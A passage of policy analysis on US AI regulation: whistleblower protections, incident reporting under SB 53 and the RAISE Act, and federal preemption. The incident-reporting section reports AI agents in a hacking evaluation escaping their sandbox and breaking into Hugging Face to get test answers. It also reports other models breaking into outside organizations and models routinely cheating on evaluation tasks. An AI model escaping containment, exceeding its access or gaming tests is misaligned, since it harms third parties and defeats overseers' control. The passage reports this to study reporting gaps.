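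McCandlish's disclosure supports Arnold and Bernardo's argument for updating, but it also exposes a weakness in their two-stage filter. The capability tests can exempt harmless models above the compute threshold, but a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below it and never be tested. To catch such a model, a state would need a lower threshold, such as 10²⁵, or a capability test that applies regardless of compute. Either change would mean testing more models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also warns of the opposite error, in which a broad definition imposes unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models.

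### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a danger long before a regulator does. Protecting those who report it is one of the less divisive ideas in AI policy. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of SB 53, which began as a bill largely about whistleblowers.

Charlie Bullock and Arnold commented on this part of the working group's draft in April 2025. The draft seemed to suggest protecting employees who reported a lawful but dangerous practice only if the practice violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since each new policy would give employees more to report. They preferred the test in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, under which the employee must reasonably believe that there is a "substantial and specific danger to public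 health or safety."

They also pointed out that the draft had overlooked section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which already protects employees who report violations of any law to the government or within their company. A new statute would therefore add little unless it also protected employees who report dangers that involve no violation. They recommended a secure government hotline or office to receive reports, with procedures for acting on them. They thought this might matter even more than protection from retaliation, because a warning is of little use if no official knows what to do with it. A secure channel would also benefit companies by making leaks of trade secrets less likely.

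The working group's final report kept whistleblower protection among its main tools for transparency. SB 53 then adopted a test close to the one Bullock and Arnold favored. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, whether or not those activities violate company policy. Bullock and Arnold had cited an early version of SB 53 as a bill that already protected reports of "critical risks", so the similarity is not evidence that their comments influenced the law.

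The enacted protection is narrower than their proposal in two ways. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. And the employee's job must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This provision would not protect an engineer on another team who noticed a lawful but dangerous practice. That engineer could still rely on section 1102.5 to report that the company had broken SB 53, for instance by ignoring its own framework. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes more generally that the law's binding duties give employees more violations to report.

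San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that under these rules, companies could legally have fired many well-known AI whistleblowers, either because of their job titles or because they spoke up before any harm occurred. The criticism about job titles is stronger, because SB 53 covers dangers as well as completed harms. Still, an employee may find it hard to connect an early warning sign to a disaster on the scale the law requires.

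SB 53 partly meets the call for a reporting process. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) counts this channel among the law's strengths. Employees can also go to the attorney general, and the state's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. None of these is quite the dedicated office for AI whistleblowers that Bullock and Arnold had in mind.

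### Incident reporting and internal models

Developers also have to report some incidents themselves. The deadlines and penalties differ between the two states, and SB 1047 would have been tougher than either law on a developer whose violation caused harm.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
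| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of training compute cost | $1 million | $3 million |

SB 53 shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's legislature originally set the RAISE penalties at $10 million and $30 million. The fine for a first violation is now $1 million, which is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to it.

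A reporting deadline applies only if the law counts an event as an incident, and the definition may not have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

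SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass death or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

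OpenAI could dispute whether the breach met each of these conditions. The agents evaded their restrictions, but they may have just been using every available means to finish the task, and public accounts do not reveal whether they tried to hide the evasion. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited financial loss and no physical injury. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under any of the three state laws. OpenAI did disclose the breach to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

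SB 53's compute threshold may leave a second gap. According to MBHB's *AI News Roundup*, Anthropic audited more than 141,000 test logs after the Hugging Face breach and found that Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into three outside organizations since April. A commenter in the backslashN discussion guesses that Opus 4.5 through 4.8 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If so, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report a break-in by Opus 4.7 even if it had killed someone.

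Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, revealed advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or exposed a security failure. Model theft and loss of control would count even if they caused no harm. Agencies would have the power to refine these categories by rule and to investigate serious incidents, since existing laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. An investigator could find out how secure the sandbox was, how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took and whether there had been earlier warnings.

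They also want governments to know more about the models that companies use internally. These models are usually more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face breach involved a model that only OpenAI could use. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can backfire if the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, because a company that looks less carefully will have less to disclose.

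Arnold repeated the main demands at the August 24 event, held after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced containment failures. "Voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient," he said in a statement published by LawAI. He called for mandatory incident reporting with power to investigate, greater visibility into internal deployments and a defined government response. He wanted all three in place before the next major incident.

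One objection is that reporting would create too much work. California's working group itself warned that adverse events are hard to define and that governments may lack the staff to monitor reports. A trigger as broad as "unexpected" could produce very many reports, since the evaluation group METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden by letting companies report most events periodically, combine and anonymize reports, and send a brief notice while still dealing with an emergency. They would also protect confidential information. These measures would help companies more than agencies, which would still have to read the reports.

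Conflicting state rules are currently a smaller problem than critics of state regulation suggest. Because the three states share a definition, a company could meet both the New York and the California deadlines for ordinary incidents by reporting everything within 72 hours. But the shared definition also repeats one state's drafting gap in the other two. Arnold and Llerena's remedy is for agencies to refine the definition by rule, but if agencies in California, New York and Illinois each did so, the three versions would probably diverge.

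States may also be the wrong recipients for some of this information. Arnold and Llerena write that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security risks, and they criticize state laws that restrict sharing what companies disclose about internal use. By December 2026, Arnold was calling on Congress to act, in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (2026), written with Spencer Amdur.

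## Federal preemption of state AI law

Arnold asked Congress to protect state tort law in November 2023, before the federal government had done much to regulate AI. The last of the four problems in his Senate statement was that federal law might obstruct lawsuits. He expected companies to argue that it preempts state tort law and that Section 230, the federal liability shield for online platforms, covers generative AI. He warned that if courts agreed, people could lose their claims and the largest developers would gain "sweeping immunity".

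### The savings clause and Section 230

To block the first argument, Arnold recommended that any federal AI legislation include a savings clause saying that federal law does not "eliminate, constrain, or preempt existing remedies under state law." He called requirements set in advance "much-needed", but wanted to keep state tort law alongside federal rules because tort law compensates victims and lets courts keep adjusting the standard of care as new harms appear.

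In *Geier*, the Supreme Court rejected a tort claim even though the federal car-safety statute had a savings clause. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict that Honda should have installed an airbag would have taken that choice away. If a federal agency let AI developers choose among several testing methods, a developer could make the same argument. Congress could reduce this risk by stating that federal rules are minimums and that obeying them is no defense to a tort claim. Arnold's word "existing" might also fail to protect a remedy that a state created later, such as the one in Rhode Island's SB 358.

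The clause Arnold recommended in 2023 would protect victims' remedies, but probably not SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither gives victims a new right to sue. A federal law that replaced both statutes but left tort law alone would therefore be consistent with the recommendation.

Section 230 raises a separate problem because it generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory lie on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network. Arnold argued that Section 230 should not apply to a generative model, because the model creates new content instead of hosting existing information. A company might reply that the user's prompt or the training data supplied the information, which is more plausible when a chatbot summarizes a defamatory article than when it invents the lie. Arnold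 wanted Congress to settle the matter by stating that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. A savings clause would not be enough, because Section 230 is a separate statute that itself overrides inconsistent state law.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws. The moratorium would have covered any law that specifically targets AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. The bill contained no federal AI rules to replace those laws. That month, a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 40 states and territories urged Congress to reject the moratorium, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*.

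Supporters then tried to make the moratorium more acceptable. They renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, added exceptions and applied it only to states that accepted new federal broadband money, as Bullock (2025) recounts in *AI Federalism*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

On November 20, 2025, Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Supporters had looked for bills that were likely to pass anyway because an ordinary bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Bullock calculated that Republicans would have to win over seven Democrats to reach 60. Josh Hawley, a Republican co-sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, called the preemption measure "a terrible provision", according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. The attempt had failed by early December.

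Bullock is the only named author of *AI Federalism* and LawAI's analyses of the executive order that followed, so their conclusions are his. He doesn't object to deregulation as such. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while Congress reduced federal regulation of them. But Congress understood air travel well by then, and nobody proposed to displace every state law about airplanes. State laws on such matters as lost luggage and airport zoning stayed in force.

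Most supporters of the moratorium said federal rules would come later. Bullock thought the moratorium would make those rules less likely, because Congress would already have given away what it could offer in exchange for them. That seems right, since companies would have little reason to accept federal duties once state laws were gone. The moratorium also lacked the federal safety requirements that Arnold had wanted in 2023.

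### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. An executive order directs federal officials in how to use the powers they already have. It cannot repeal or preempt a state law. Preemption requires an act of Congress or an agency rule that Congress has authorized. As Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Trump's order does not purport to preempt any state law. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

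The president could still make state AI laws riskier and more expensive to keep. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones.

One theory for those lawsuits is the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts infer this doctrine from Congress's power over interstate commerce and use it to strike down some state laws even where Congress has not acted. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that proposals such as the RAISE Act burden national commerce and are unlikely to make anyone much safer.

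Bullock expects this argument to fail against the best-known frontier laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork, though they affected farmers in other states. Bullock reads the case to mean that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors local businesses. *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) also lets courts strike down a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To strike down the RAISE Act under *Pike*, a judge would have to reject the New York legislature's view of what makes people safer.

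Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt state ones. The FCC probably lacks the power to issue one, because its statute covers telecommunications and information services, and courts do not treat AI systems as either. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) reports that even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, thinks the agency is "highly unlikely" to succeed. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds that courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer.

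Bullock considers the threat to federal grants the part of the order most likely to influence state legislation. Congress created a $42.45 billion broadband program in 2021, and states had planned to spend an estimated $21 billion or more of it on things other than building networks. Under the order, the Commerce Department would try to withhold that money from states with laws on its list. California can afford to lose the money more easily than a small rural state can.

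A state that sued might well win. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the administration could not make transportation grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. A judge there has since permanently barred similar conditions on public safety grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement*. Neither case involved AI, and a lawsuit could delay a state's money for years even if the state won.

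LawAI's US team discussed the order with CNN, the *Financial Times*, Politico, NBC and The Verge. LawAI does not attribute any of the remarks to a particular person, so its account is not evidence of Arnold's view of the order.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on technology that generates fake nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

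On September 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continued, and xAI appealed. The judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The case has limited value as a precedent on preemption because xAI's claim rests on freedom of speech.

### Federal standards proposed in 2026

Bullock had predicted that a new moratorium would have a realistic chance only if it came with substantive federal rules. Lawmakers in both chambers tried that combination in 2026.

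On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

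A September Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Whether such a bill would help or harm victims depends on who can enforce the new duty and whether victims can still bring state tort claims. If Congress displaced state tort law and let only a federal agency enforce the duty of care, the agency could fine a careless developer after the attack on the water supply, but the residents could not sue the developer. Arnold's savings clause would let them sue under state law. Congress could also protect them by creating a federal right to sue, as the AI LEAD Act would.

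A federal law can displace tort claims without mentioning them. Federal law on medical devices preempts state "requirements" that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that such requirements include the duties imposed by ordinary tort law, so it barred claims over a device that federal regulators had approved. A bill that overrode state "requirements" for AI models could have the same effect.

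In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law for now. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

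### "Generally applicable" laws

Supporters of preemption often promise to spare "generally applicable" state laws. The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress would spare such laws in areas like fraud and consumer protection, according to the podcast DX Today. The phrase refers to laws that do not single out AI, but its exact meaning is unsettled. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, reports that LawAI found no court decisions that do much to clarify it, and he expects courts to reach different conclusions.

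Tennessee's ELVIS Act is a hard case because it prohibits copying a musician's voice with any technology, but legislators passed it in response to AI. State laws against unfair and deceptive business practices are easier cases. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general used such laws to sue OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Bullock thinks SB 53 would probably fall outside the exception. The other entries in this table apply his basic definition.

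| State law | Does it single out AI? | Would the exception save it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Probably not |
| California's AB 316, on the autonomy defense | Yes | Probably not |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Not by name | Unclear |
| Laws against unfair business practices | No | Probably |
| Ordinary negligence law | No | Probably |

Ordinary negligence claims seem safe from preemption, but some of their usefulness to victims depends on state laws that Congress could preempt. If a developer ignored its own safety framework, a plaintiff could now cite the violation of SB 53 as evidence of carelessness, an argument that would be lost if Congress displaced SB 53. If a court recognized a new duty to test models for dangerous capabilities, a developer might also argue that the court had created an AI-specific rule.

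The exception would also fail to cover Arnold's own proposals if states tried to adopt them, because a state law that imposed strict liability for AI attacks on infrastructure, or declared AI systems to be products, would single out AI. Courts could keep applying existing tort law, but state legislatures could not fix its gaps. A savings clause for all state tort remedies, including new ones, would protect much more.

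### How much to preempt

The case for preemption is strongest for rules about how companies build models. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for everyone. Separate reports and deadlines for each state cost money, and an early mistake can become hard to undo. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was so unpopular that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had signed it, supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. Trump has also argued that the United States must be "unified" to compete with China.

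Bullock accepts much of this. He thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development because so much of it is interstate commerce. But he argued in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect imposed no significant burden on developers, and that most state bills never pass.

His larger objection is that nobody can divide responsibility for a new technology in advance. American homes began to get electricity in the 1880s. Cities regulated it first, states took over from 1907, and Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales in 1935, after courts had struck down state attempts to regulate them. A ten-year ban on state electricity laws in the 1880s would have left Congress to license electricians. The comparison's weakness is that AI may develop too fast to allow decades of trial and error. That makes a quick federal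 law more attractive, but it also makes a long ban on state laws more dangerous.

Bullock therefore favors selective preemption. Congress would decide what it wants to regulate, then displace only state laws on the same subject. If it created federal whistleblower protections and transparency duties for frontier developers, it could preempt the corresponding parts of SB 53 but would leave state laws on self-driving cars alone. Bullock suggests preemption might last two years, after which Congress could use what it had learned. Under a similar proposal from Dean Ball, a federal transparency law would displace four categories of state law for three years. Bullock thinks Ball strikes roughly the right balance, though he considers one category, "mental health", much too broad.

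The Obernolte–Trahan draft is closer to this model than the 2025 moratorium was, because it is shorter and comes with federal duties. But the phrase "targeting the development of AI models" could cover more than the risks those duties address. For example, a state law about the energy used in training might count, even if the federal law did nothing about energy.

The argument for one national rule is much weaker for tort law, since companies in other industries already sell nationwide under the tort laws of 50 states. Combining federal reporting rules with state tort claims would avoid most of the duplicated paperwork without taking away victims' right to compensation. Arnold recommended a similar division in 2023, and it is consistent with his later doubts about whether states can handle national security risks.
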